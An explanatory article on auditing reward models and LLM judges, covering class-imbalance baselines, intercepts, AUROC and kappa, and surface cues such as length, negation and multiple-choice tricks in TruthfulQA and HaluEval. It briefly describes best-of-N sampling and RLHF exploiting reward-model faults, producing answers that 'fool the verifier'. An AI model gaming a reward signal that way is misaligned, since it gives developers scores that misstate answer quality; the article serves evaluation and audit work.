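# Controlling for answer-class imbalance and style when auditing reward models

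## What a reward model learns, and how a high score can mislead

A reward model is a language model that developers have modified to give an answer a score, a single number that serves as a proxy for the answer's quality. Developers of AI assistants need this score because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or truthful answer, and human judges are too slow to rate everything a system produces. So they collect a limited set of human judgements, train the model on them, and use it to rate other answers. They test the model on judgements they kept out of training and report its accuracy.

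Auditing a reward model means asking where its accuracy on held-out judgements comes from. Suppose the model gives the better answer the higher score in 80 of 100 test pairs. It may be responding to what makes those answers better, or the better answers in this collection may mostly be longer and the score may track length. Either explanation could produce this result, because the held-out judgements come from the same collection and would share the same link between quality and length.

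### From a language model to a score

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its final layer turns an internal representation, a list of a few thousand numbers, into one number for each of roughly 50,000 vocabulary entries. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. OpenAI built the reward model for InstructGPT, an early assistant, this way, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes.

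The rest of the network keeps what it learned from ordinary text. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a blog post that looks for interpretable features inside one reward model, suggests that training mostly reuses concepts the language model already had, though it calls this hypothesis unsubstantiated. If that's right, the model already has some representation of "long answer" or "speaker in doubt" before it sees any judgements, and training only has to weight it.

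The usual training data are pairwise labels: a prompt, two answers, and a mark saying which answer a judge preferred. To connect scores with preferences, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a hidden strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If we write each strength as e raised to a score r, the rule becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

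Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable by minimising the loss −log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse)) over the pairs. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers tie, 0.13 when the better one leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

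The formula uses only the difference between scores. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves every preference probability unchanged. A score of −7 therefore has meaning only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

The same formula shows how a surface cue gets into the score. (A surface cue is a feature of the wording that predicts the label without being the thing the label stands for.) Write the score as r = q + w·s, where s measures some feature of the wording, such as length, and q covers everything else. For one pair, the slope of the loss with respect to w is

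−(1 − sigmoid(lead)) × (s of the better answer − s of the worse answer),

where the lead is r(better) − r(worse). If training starts with all scores equal, the average slope is minus one half of the average gap in s. Any gap at all, whatever its origin, pushes w away from zero. Later in training, pairs in which the better answer already has a comfortable lead hardly count any more, and w keeps growing only if the feature helps with the pairs that are left.

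A reader of the blog post counted strings in the training part of Anthropic's HH data, a public collection of human preferences between assistant answers. The string that begins a web address appeared only in the preferred answer in 199 pairs, and only in the rejected answer in 940. A rule that marks down whichever answer contains a web address is right on 83% of the pairs it applies to. The reward model in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* was trained on this data, and it scored made-up web addresses below an irrelevant fact about Paris. It is a small model on an old base, and its author would be very surprised to find the same faults in the reward model behind ChatGPT. But the imbalance in the data would push any model trained on it towards scoring web addresses lower.

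### Single-answer labels, and judges without training

Some reward models learn from one answer at a time. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school problem, labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a "verifier" to output the probability that a solution is correct. A solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning therefore counts as correct, as they acknowledge. The method is still in use. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) trains its verifier on 16 candidate answers to each of about 7,300 questions, with a sigmoid output and binary cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label.

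Both kinds of model are classifiers trained on labels. They differ in how the labels are arranged, and this difference depends little on subject matter. For example, developers can pair correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and train on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

A language model can also judge answers without being fitted as a reward model. A person gives it instructions for judging, a question and one or more answers, and it writes a verdict. When this is the same language model that a trained classifier starts from, it is the base model of the audit. According to Lambert's textbook, prompted judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on tests made for reward models, but the evidence was already mixed in the year the book appeared. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scored over 100 models on prompts that mostly had one acceptable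 answer and three bad ones, where guessing earns 25% instead of the 50% it earns on pairs. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 77.2, and the best trained reward model scored 76.7.

The base model is also useful in an audit because it has not been fitted to the labels under examination, so it cannot have learned a cue from them. If a trained classifier beats its own base model by a wide margin, the extra accuracy came from the labels, but it remains unclear whether the classifier learned a skill or a cue. A base model can also have biases of its own, and people who write judging prompts expect this. For example, the prompt for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, reproduced in Lambert's textbook, includes the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation."

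### What the score is for

Developers build reward models so that they can act on the scores, so a wrong score can do harm, whereas it would do little if it were only reported in a results table. Developers act on the scores in two main ways.

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Cobbe and colleagues did this with N = 100. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats over thousands of batches or more. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score to limit how far training could exploit the reward model's mistakes. The penalty grows as the model being trained drifts away from a frozen earlier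 copy of itself. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) names two other uses of reward models, filtering training data and automated red-teaming (the search for prompts that make a model misbehave).

Both methods look for answers with high scores, so a rare fault in the reward model affects the result more often. Suppose one answer in 100 has some quirk that the reward model wrongly puts above everything else. The quirk barely lowers accuracy in a test with ordinary pairs. But an answer with the quirk wins about 4% of the time with best-of-4, 63% with best-of-100 and 98% with best-of-400. Something like this seems to have happened in the mathematics experiments. Cobbe and colleagues found that performance rose with the number of candidates up to 400 and then began to fall, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding solutions "that fool the verifier". A small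 verifier paired with a large generator also did remarkably well, which they took as a hint that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics".

Accuracy also matters differently for best-of-N and RLHF. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is optimal for best-of-N but can do worse than a less accurate one in RLHF. Compatible with this, Malik and colleagues found in experiments that RLHF results could degrade significantly when the reward model came from a different family of language models than the model being trained, so choosing the reward model at the top of the leaderboard didn't guarantee a good outcome.

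A reward model's accuracy may not reveal that it has learned the wrong features. InstructGPT's developers split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the training labelers with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A developer could reasonably conclude from these figures that the reward model was about as accurate as the labels allow, but could not tell which features of the answers it relied on. If the labelers shared a preference for long answers, a model that rewarded length would also do well on the fifth group.

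### Two confounds

A confound is a third factor that gets mixed up with the thing one is trying to measure. *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge*, a guide for readers of medical research, describes confounding as "a mixing or blurring of effects". Suppose a haulage company finds that make A trucks go further on a litre of fuel than make B trucks, but its dispatchers mostly send make A down motorways and make B through city traffic. The route is a confound, so the company has to compare the trucks on the same kind of road to learn which make is more efficient. Similarly, a reward model may reach high accuracy in an audit because the data is easy rather than because the model judges answers well.

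Two such shortcuts need separate treatment, and answer-class imbalance is the simpler one. An answer class is a label such as correct or incorrect. If one class is much more common than the other, a model can be right most of the time by always predicting it. With four wrong solutions for every right one, for example, a model that always predicts "incorrect" is right 80% of the time. This works when the labels are on single answers. An output layer usually includes a constant that it adds to every score. If the model has learned nothing else, binary cross-entropy loss is lowest when the sigmoid of that constant equals the share of correct answers in the data, so the model will learn the base rate even if it extracts nothing from the text.

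The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between r(A) and r(B), so a constant in both scores cancels. A judge that sees both answers at once and always picks the first does no better, because it is right 50% of the time when the order is randomised. Comparing answers in pairs therefore solves the problem of imbalance, at least for constant guesses.

But the wording of the answers can reintroduce the imbalance. For example, 100 yes/no questions might include 70 whose true answer is "No". If each question gets one answer opening with "Yes" and one opening with "No", the labels are perfectly balanced, with 100 true answers and 100 false. Yet a scorer that prefers any answer opening with "No" gets 70 pairs right without using the question. Real benchmarks have this problem. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that six features of the wording, mostly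 negation, were enough to tell true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy in the paired version of TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions.

Style is the other confound, and it can occur without class imbalance. In either data layout, good answers may be longer or more confidently worded than bad ones. Fein and colleagues tested five recent reward models, most of them near the top of the public rankings, and found that biases related to length and confident wording persist despite years of work to remove them. A predictor can exploit class imbalance without any input text, so an auditor can detect this with arithmetic on the labels. Exploiting style requires the answer but not the question, and to detect it the auditor has to analyze the texts.

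A style cue is sometimes legitimate. A question about a popular misconception often deserves a "No", as Namjoo and colleagues grant, and a longer answer sometimes contains more of what the user needed. A correlation between length and quality is not evidence of a fault in the reward model. The score is misleading when it follows the cue in answers where cue and quality diverge, and best-of-N and RLHF are very good at finding such answers.

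### Three questions for an audit

An audit therefore has to establish several things separately, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) divides them conveniently. The paper covers a related subject, judges that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and name the step that caused the failure. Three of its four tests apply directly to reward models.

To test whether a cue predicts the label, an auditor can give a simple predictor only the cue, or only a part of the input that isn't enough to determine the label, and measure how well it does. The result describes the data, whether or not any reward model has used the cue.

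An auditor can test whether a model uses a cue by changing the cue, leaving the substance alone, and checking whether the score changes. Two models may respond differently on the same data. One of Xu and Gao's benchmarks was built in a way that accidentally revealed the faulty step, and judges they had fine-tuned on the labels beat a prompted GPT-4.1 by 41 points. When they added text that moved this cue without moving the error, the fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while the prompted judges lost at most 9.

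A reward model may give some weight to a cue such as length and still be good at spotting errors, in which case its use of the cue is only a minor flaw. To check whether the model still judges well where the cue fails, an auditor can compute its accuracy on just the items that a cue-only predictor gets wrong. The stronger the cue, the fewer such items there are. If length predicts the label 95% of the time, a test set of 1,000 pairs contains only 50 of them.

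## Majority-class baselines: has the model learned to judge, or only the base rate?

A classifier that learns nothing from the text can still learn the base rate, through the constant in its output layer. It then matches the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. To find where the constant settles, suppose a share p of the training answers is correct and the classifier gives every answer the same score b. Its average cross-entropy loss is then

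L(b) = −p log sigmoid(b) − (1 − p) log(1 − sigmoid(b)).

The slope of this loss with respect to b is sigmoid(b) − p. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, so sigmoid(b) = p, which gives b = log(p / (1 − p)). If 30% of the answers are correct, b settles at −0.85. The loss falls from 0.69 at b = 0 to 0.61, and the classifier labels every answer "incorrect", with 70% accuracy.

Statisticians call this kind of constant an intercept. A classifier that finds useful information in the text also learns an intercept, and both can raise its accuracy. An auditor can't tell from accuracy alone how much each contributed.

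Unlike a trained classifier, a prompted base model has no intercept fitted to these labels. An auditor typically asks it whether an answer is correct and compares the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The balance between the two depends on the model's training text and the wording of the prompt. If the model leans towards "Yes", it will call too many answers correct, even if it gives "Yes" a higher probability for good answers than for bad ones. Comparing the two models on accuracy therefore favours the classifier, even if it is no better at telling good answers from bad.

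### A worse judge with higher accuracy

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. There are 1,000 answers, of which 300 are correct.

| Judge | Right on correct answers (of 300) | Right on incorrect answers (of 700) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "incorrect" | 0 | 700 | 70% | 50% | 0 |
| Prompted base model | 270 | 350 | 62% | 70% | 0.31 |
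| Trained classifier | 60 | 665 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 0.19 |

The classifier beats the constant guess by only 2.5 points, although training on the labels seems to have added 10.5 points of accuracy. It classifies four out of five correct answers as incorrect. It correctly classifies 95% of the incorrect answers, largely because it classifies 905 of the 1,000 answers as incorrect.

The classifier rarely labels an answer correct, but when it does, it is right more often than the base model. It labels 95 answers correct and is right about 60 of them (63%), while the base model labels 620 correct and is right about roughly 270 (44%). Someone who needs only a few trustworthy answers might therefore prefer the classifier. But the table doesn't show how well the base model would do if it were equally strict, so we can't tell from it which is the better judge.

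Published accuracies raise the same problem. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, GPT-judge, to label answers to their questions true or false. It agreed with human evaluations 90–96% of the time on answers from models held out of its training. The best model they evaluated was truthful on 58% of the questions, so always saying "true" would be right 58% of the time on answers like these, and 90% would be a large improvement. If a weaker model were truthful on only 15% of the questions, always saying "false" would score 85%, and 90% would be only five points better. An audit therefore needs to compute this baseline separately for every model whose answers the classifier labels.

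### What the other metrics measure

Per-class recall is the share of a class's answers that the judge labels correctly. The base model's recall is 90% for correct answers and 50% for incorrect ones, while the trained classifier's is 20% and 95%. Recall doesn't change when one class becomes more common, as long as the kinds of answers within each class stay the same. Users can't work out from recall alone how often a positive verdict is right, because that also depends on the base rate.

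Balanced accuracy averages recall on correct and incorrect answers, so any constant guess scores exactly 50%. The average doesn't show whether a judge does worse on one class. A judge that identifies 90% of correct answers but only 50% of incorrect ones scores 70%, the same as a judge that identifies 70% of each. Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold, the score above which the judge labels an answer "correct".

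AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn good answer scores higher than a randomly drawn bad one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to all of them, such as an intercept, does not change it. This makes it the natural metric for separating judgement from base rate. But a model with an excellent AUROC may still label every answer "correct", which matters to anyone who acts on the labels.

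Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect if the judge handed out its labels at random, at the rates it actually uses them:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

The base model labels 62% of the answers "correct", and 30% are correct. Expected agreement is therefore 0.30 × 0.62 + 0.70 × 0.38 = 0.452. Observed agreement is 0.62, so kappa is (0.62 − 0.452) / 0.548, or about 0.31. A constant guess would have a kappa of zero. Kappa still depends on the base rate, so values from datasets with different class shares are hard to compare. With the same recalls, the model would have a kappa of 0.40 if half the answers were correct and 0.07 if only 5% were.

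The best constant guess can depend on the metric. F1 combines recall for one class with precision, the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right. In the invented example, always saying "correct" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 30%, which gives an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.30 for the trained classifier. An auditor who compared the classifier only with "always incorrect", the strongest constant guess on accuracy, would miss that always saying "correct" beats the classifier on F1.

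Xu and Gao found such a case in Aegis, a benchmark in which a judge reads a conversation among several AI agents and identifies which of them were at fault. They compared GPT-4.1 with a rule that blames every agent in every conversation. Over 600 conversations, the rule got a micro-F1 (F1 computed over all the accusations pooled together) of 49.2%, and GPT-4.1 got 50.0%, a gap well within sampling error. The rule's precision was only 37.8%, but its high recall made up for it. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for the rule.

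The tie arose partly because many names in the labels differed from the names in the conversations by a capital letter or a stray space. After Xu and Gao corrected for this, GPT-4.1 led the constant guess by 4.3 points on micro-F1 (interval 2.3 to 6.3) and by 19.5 points on exact sets. So micro-F1 could distinguish the two, but it still made the difference look small.

### Giving both judges the same base rate

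If the classifier can learn the base rate from the training labels, the base model's decision threshold should be fitted to the same labels. The auditor computes log P("Yes") − log P("No") for every training answer, finds the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the training labels, and applies it to the test answers. Only the threshold changes, so the base model's ranking of the answers stays the same.

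In the invented example, we can work out each judge's results at any threshold if we assume that its scores follow a bell curve within each class and that the two curves are equally wide. The recalls then determine how far apart the curves are. At its best threshold, the base model gets about 148 of the correct answers and 632 of the incorrect ones right, an accuracy of 78%. The trained classifier is already close to its best threshold, where its accuracy is still below 73%. If the base model's threshold is raised until it passes only 35 incorrect answers, as the classifier does, it passes about 107 correct ones, compared with the classifier's 60. Under this assumption, the classifier is the worse judge, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.82, and its lead in accuracy came entirely from its intercept.

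Something similar seems to have happened in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), which compared prompted language models with fine-tuned classifiers at deciding whether a text was factually consistent with its source. The test set had 640 items from four datasets, and experts relabelled those on which an ensemble of language models disagreed with the original label. On the corrected labels, a prompted Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was only 55% accurate, while DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model fine-tuned on the datasets' own labels, reached 73%. But Llama 3 had the higher AUROC (0.86 against 0.80), which means it ranked the items better, so its low accuracy was probably due to a badly placed threshold. The corrected labels may favour language models somewhat, because the experts re-examined only items that language models had flagged. The models are old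 by now, but the arithmetic behind the discrepancy doesn't depend on their age.

Nahum and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned classifier had learned a skewed base rate from flawed labels. Where the original labels were right, 36% of the items were consistent with their source, and the classifier rated 35% consistent. Where the original labels were wrong, 58% of the items were consistent, but the classifier still rated only 36% consistent. The classifier could have learned to rate about a third of all items consistent, or it could have learned to reproduce the annotators' mistakes. The labels are binary, so the annotators had marked the other 42% of the mislabelled items as consistent. A classifier that reproduced their mistakes would rate roughly 42% of these items consistent, which isn't far from 36%, especially as there were only about 84 of them.

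One can also make the comparison fair from the classifier's side. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds that an answer is correct are the sum of a term for the evidence in the text and a term for the base rate, log(p / (1 − p)). If the base rate changes from p to q and the answers within each class stay the same in kind, the corrected log-odds are

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(q / (1 − q)) − log(p / (1 − p)).

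If 30% of the answers in a classifier's training set were correct and the test set is balanced, we should therefore add 0.85 to its log-odds that an answer is correct. This raises a predicted probability of 40% to 61%.

This matters when an auditor tests on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, which is otherwise the simplest way to keep a constant guess from scoring well. On such a set, each judge's expected accuracy equals its balanced accuracy, so the classifier in the example would score 57.5%. That score is partly unfair to the classifier, because its threshold suits data in which correct answers are rare. The correction raises its accuracy to about 66% under the bell-curve assumption. The base model would reach 74% with its best threshold for balanced data, so the classifier still scores lower, but by 8 points rather than 12.5.

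### Prompting the base model with random labels

A base model may also do badly because a bare question doesn't make the task clear. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 base models often did no better than guessing on three judging tasks, even with a carefully optimised prompt. They then fine-tuned the models on labels the models had generated themselves. Accuracy reached 77.0% on solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, compared with 78.1% after fine-tuning on the true labels. On TruthfulQA the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%.

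So most of the gain from fine-tuning on true labels was possible without any true labels. The models could already tell correct from incorrect answers to a large extent, and training brought this ability out. An auditor who sees a trained classifier beat its prompted base model by 20 or 30 points shouldn't conclude that it learned to judge from the labels, even after ruling out a difference in intercepts.

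This method also produced the constant guess. It searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another, and a label that never varies is the easiest to predict. Wen and colleagues blocked this solution with simple rules, for instance that two answers can't each be better than the other. When they removed the rule for comparisons of assistant answers, the search almost always gave every comparison the same label. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA.

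An auditor can easily make the task clearer to the base model, without giving it any information from the true labels, by putting several example answers in the prompt and labeling them at random. The examples show what the answers look like and which verdicts are possible, but not what separates good answers from bad ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) used such a prompt as one of its baselines and a prompt with true labels as an upper limit. If a trained classifier does no better than the random-label prompt on a metric that ignores the intercept, its training labels have added little beyond the format.

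The random labels should be balanced, however, because the examples in a prompt can also shift the threshold. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) showed this in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 judge that compared each answer to a question about a video with a reference answer and output "Yes" or "No". They changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. Two people provided the human verdicts on 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another language model broke ties.

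On the first dataset, NExT-QA, the human consensus accepted 56.5% of the answers. With two "Yes" and two "No" examples, the judge accepted 55.0% or 55.5%, depending on the examples. With three "Yes" examples and one "No", it accepted 86.0%, wrongly accepting 66 answers and wrongly rejecting 7. On the second dataset, acceptance rose less, to 83.0% against a human rate of 63.5%. Three "No" examples and one "Yes" did not lower acceptance comparably, with rates of 58.0% and 64.0%.

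The counts also show how little can be learned from raw agreement. A judge that accepted every NExT-QA answer would agree with the human consensus 56.5% of the time. The judge with mostly "Yes" examples agreed 63.5% of the time, but it rejected only 21 of the 87 answers that the humans rejected. One of the two balanced prompts had lower agreement, at 59.0%. An auditor who looked only at agreement might well have chosen the skewed prompt over that balanced one.

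Ahmad and colleagues conclude that an imbalanced prompt can raise a judge's acceptance rate but not lower it, at least within the range they tested. They suggest that the judge already leans slightly towards "Yes", so "No" examples first have to overcome this lean. The evidence that the effect is one-sided is thin, because only one set of examples had mostly "Yes" labels, and it also contained a different mix of question types. Prompts with a single example support the direction of the effect, as "Yes" examples led to acceptance rates 5 to 7 points higher than "No" examples. They studied only one judge and didn't record the probabilities needed to test their explanation.

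With one randomly drawn example in the prompt, the acceptance rate on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% across five draws. This 18-point gap was larger than the difference between the average results of any two prompting methods tested. A base model audited with a single prompt may therefore look lenient or strict by chance, so the auditor should average over several draws and report the spread.

### When imbalance damages the ranking

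So far the imbalance has only shifted a threshold, which refitting can correct. It may also harm a model's ability to rank answers, which no choice of threshold can fix. Canavan and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. They varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0 to 100% and measured how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones.

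The probes most affected were unsupervised, meaning they were trained without labels. To train one, Canavan and colleagues ran the language model on two versions of every prompt, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and subtracted the average internal state for each ending. They then looked for a direction that separated the two versions. This should fail if all the training solutions are incorrect, because "Yes" is then always false and "No" always true. Subtracting the averages would remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words.

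In the experiment, probes trained only on incorrect solutions did as well as or better than probes trained on balanced data, while probes trained only on correct solutions did significantly worse. Canavan and colleagues call the first result surprising. It is puzzling because their argument applies equally to both extremes, yet only training on correct solutions hurt performance.

Their other test looks more like a realistic search for rare failures. The models had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. With 99% or more safe examples, no method that used the training set got an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on an unrelated and much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 with the larger of two Llama models. The imbalance didn't affect this probe because it wasn't trained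 on the imbalanced data. With the smaller model it reached only 0.67, so training on the easy task isn't a dependable substitute.

This is indirect evidence about reward models, which learn from labels. When labels are available, a developer can give the rare class more weight or show its examples more often, as Canavan and colleagues note, but neither method can supply information that a handful of examples don't contain. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, make this point about image classifiers with a short calculation. If a feature is unrelated to the class and present in half of all images, the probability that it is present in all n examples of the rare class, or absent from all of them, is 2^(1−n). With five examples this is 1 in 16, so about 60 out of 1,000 such features would be the same in every rare-class example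 by chance.

A large majority class helps to reveal these coincidences, because the feature is just as common in that class. But when Hackstein and Bender made the majority class 30 times as large as the rare one, performance fell again. If the same holds for text, a classifier trained on few incorrect answers will tend to rely on accidental features of those answers' wording as well as on the base rate.

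### Is the base rate legitimate information?

For some uses, a judge should take the base rate into account. If only 30% of a system's answers are correct, the judge should require stronger evidence before accepting one, just as a doctor needs stronger evidence to diagnose a rare disease than a common one. Suppose a developer wants to flag incorrect answers from a system that will keep producing 70% incorrect answers of the same kind, and both types of mistake are equally bad. Removing the intercept would then make the judge worse. Even in this case, the developer should refit the base model's threshold before comparing it with the judge, since both can use the base rate.

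The case is weaker when the rate changes, and developers use reward models to change it. Suppose they train a language model against the classifier from the invented example and the share of correct answers rises from 30% to 70%. If the recalls stay the same, the classifier's accuracy drops from 72.5% to 42.5%, while the base model's rises from 62% to 78%. Adding 1.69 to the classifier's log-odds would correct for the new rate. But someone would have to label a sample of the new answers to estimate that rate, and the correction is valid only if the incorrect answers are still of the same kind. An improved language model probably makes subtler mistakes, which the old classifier may be worse at detecting.

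The base rate can't help choose among answers to the same question, because an intercept adds the same amount to every candidate's score. A base rate that varies by question cancels in the same way, but it can still produce a high AUROC when answers to different questions are pooled. Suppose half the questions are easy and get 90% correct answers, while the other half are hard and get 10%. A scorer that only detects whether a question is easy gives every answer to an easy question the same high score and every answer to a hard one the same low score. If we draw a correct and an incorrect answer at random from the whole set, the correct one scores higher 81% of the time, and the two tie 18% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.90, even though the scorer can't distinguish between answers to the same question.

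An audit of a reward model should therefore compute AUROC or pairwise accuracy within each question and then average over questions. The GSM8K data that Canavan and colleagues built makes this easy because it has exactly one correct and one incorrect solution to every problem. The two answers in each pair share the same base rate and question difficulty, so a scorer can only do better than 50% by using something in the answers themselves.

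## Question-blind baselines: how well wording alone predicts the label

A reward model that ranks correct answers above incorrect ones to the same question may be responding to their content or to their wording. To measure how well wording alone predicts the label, an auditor can hide the question and fit a simple classifier to the answers. An answer such as "No, nothing happens" is neither right nor wrong without its question, so if the classifier still predicts the labels well, the correct and incorrect answers in the dataset differ in wording.

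*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) breaks the test into four steps. The auditor decides which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch, and scores it on the reduced test set. A new model is necessary because withholding the question from an existing reward model would give it input unlike anything in its training, and its scores would be hard to interpret.

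### Hypothesis-only baselines

The test comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding how two sentences relate. Given a premise, a second sentence (the hypothesis) can be definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption, so the classes are almost equally common and always guessing the most common class gives only 34.3% accuracy.

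Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only the words and word pairs that occur in them. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI. On MultiNLI, which covers more genres, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, where the largest class makes up about 35%. Poliak and colleagues reported similar results that year. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, credit them with introducing such baselines as a stronger alternative to the majority-class baseline.

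The cues probably came from shortcuts the workers took to write quickly. The easiest way to contradict a caption is to negate it, and "nobody" and "no" became strong signs of contradiction. So did "cat", probably because so many captions were about dogs. For entailed sentences, workers dropped details or replaced "dog" with "animal". For neutral ones, they added a reason or purpose, which made the sentences longer. The instructions may have contributed, since their example of an entailed sentence contained "animals" and "outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" predicted entailment. These cues don't make any single label wrong, so checking examples one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem.

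*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well when language models write the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share some wording patterns.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in exam-style benchmarks when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to choose among the answer options without seeing the question. On MMLU, which draws on human exams, the model scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. MMLU-Pro has ten options instead of four, with the extra wrong ones written by GPT-4 Turbo, and the model scored 41% on it, compared with 10% for guessing.

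### TruthfulQA and its multiple-choice tricks

TruthfulQA is especially important because people have used its labels both to train judges and to test models. Lin and colleagues wrote several true and false reference answers to each of 817 questions. The references were meant for grading free-form answers, so many paraphrase each other. One multiple-choice version reused them, with one true option and several false ones.

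In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja described two ways to exploit this format without seeing the question. One is to eliminate options that imply other options. If one option says that a song is about smoking weed and another says that it is about smoking marijuana, both must be wrong, because only one option can be right. The other is to pick the odd one out. For a question about staring at your reflection in a lake, five options predict something eventful, such as drowning or falling in love, and the sixth says that nothing happens.

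| Strategy on 256 questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.4% |
| Eliminate by implication where possible, then guess | 57.1% |
| Always pick the odd one out | 73% |
| Use whichever trick leaves fewer options, in theory | 79.6% |
| The same, with Gemini 1.5 Pro applying the tricks | 66.6% |

The theoretical figure assumes the tricks are applied as well as a human annotator applied them, and it may be slightly too high because that annotation contains a logical error. The 66.6% figure is more reliable. It comes from having Gemini identify the odd options and those that implied no others, then having a small decision tree choose at random from the shorter list.

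Lin and Evans, with James Chua, replied the same month with a binary-choice version. It pairs each question's true answer with one false answer, which they chose by hand to express the relevant misconception and to match the true answer's format and length where possible. They dropped 27 questions that had no suitable false answer, leaving 790 pairs. Others soon adopted this version, including *Truth Neurons* (2025), which cites Turner and Kurzeja's criticism as the reason.

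The reply also argued that past scores were probably valid. If models used the tricks, they should do better with more than two options, because with only two there is no odd one out. But nearly all models did better with two options, and their scores on the two versions were similar.

This is good evidence against heavy use of the tricks, but not against moderate use, because guessing is also easier with two options. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions. If it guesses the rest, it scores 80% on the binary version and 69% on the multiple-choice version. If it picked the odd one out whenever it didn't know, and this worked 73% of the time, it would score 89% on the multiple-choice version, and we could detect the trick because that is higher than its binary score. But if it did so on only half of those questions, it would score 79%, just below its binary score.

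More importantly, the argument is about models that haven't learned from TruthfulQA's labels. Lin and colleagues intended the benchmark only for this "zero-shot" use and suspected that examples in the prompt would inflate scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro did reach 95.5% on the old version with 256 examples in its prompt, though it may have learned the benchmark's standard of truth rather than the tricks. Trained classifiers get many more labels. GPT-judge, which labels answers to TruthfulQA questions true or false, was trained on about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 answers by language models. If the true references have a distinctive style, GPT-judge could have learned it.

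### One threshold on HaluEval

Turner and Kurzeja found an even simpler cue, answer length, in HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations (made-up claims in a model's answer). In the question-answering part, labelling every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination is 93.3% accurate, while GPT-3.5 scored 62.6% on the actual task. The best length thresholds for the dialogue and summarisation parts are 82.6% and 67.4% accurate.

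Namjoo and colleagues report that hallucinated answers in the question-answering part average 11.2 words, while accurate ones average 2.3. HaluBench, another hallucination benchmark, has the same problem because it took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples, with their labels, from this part.

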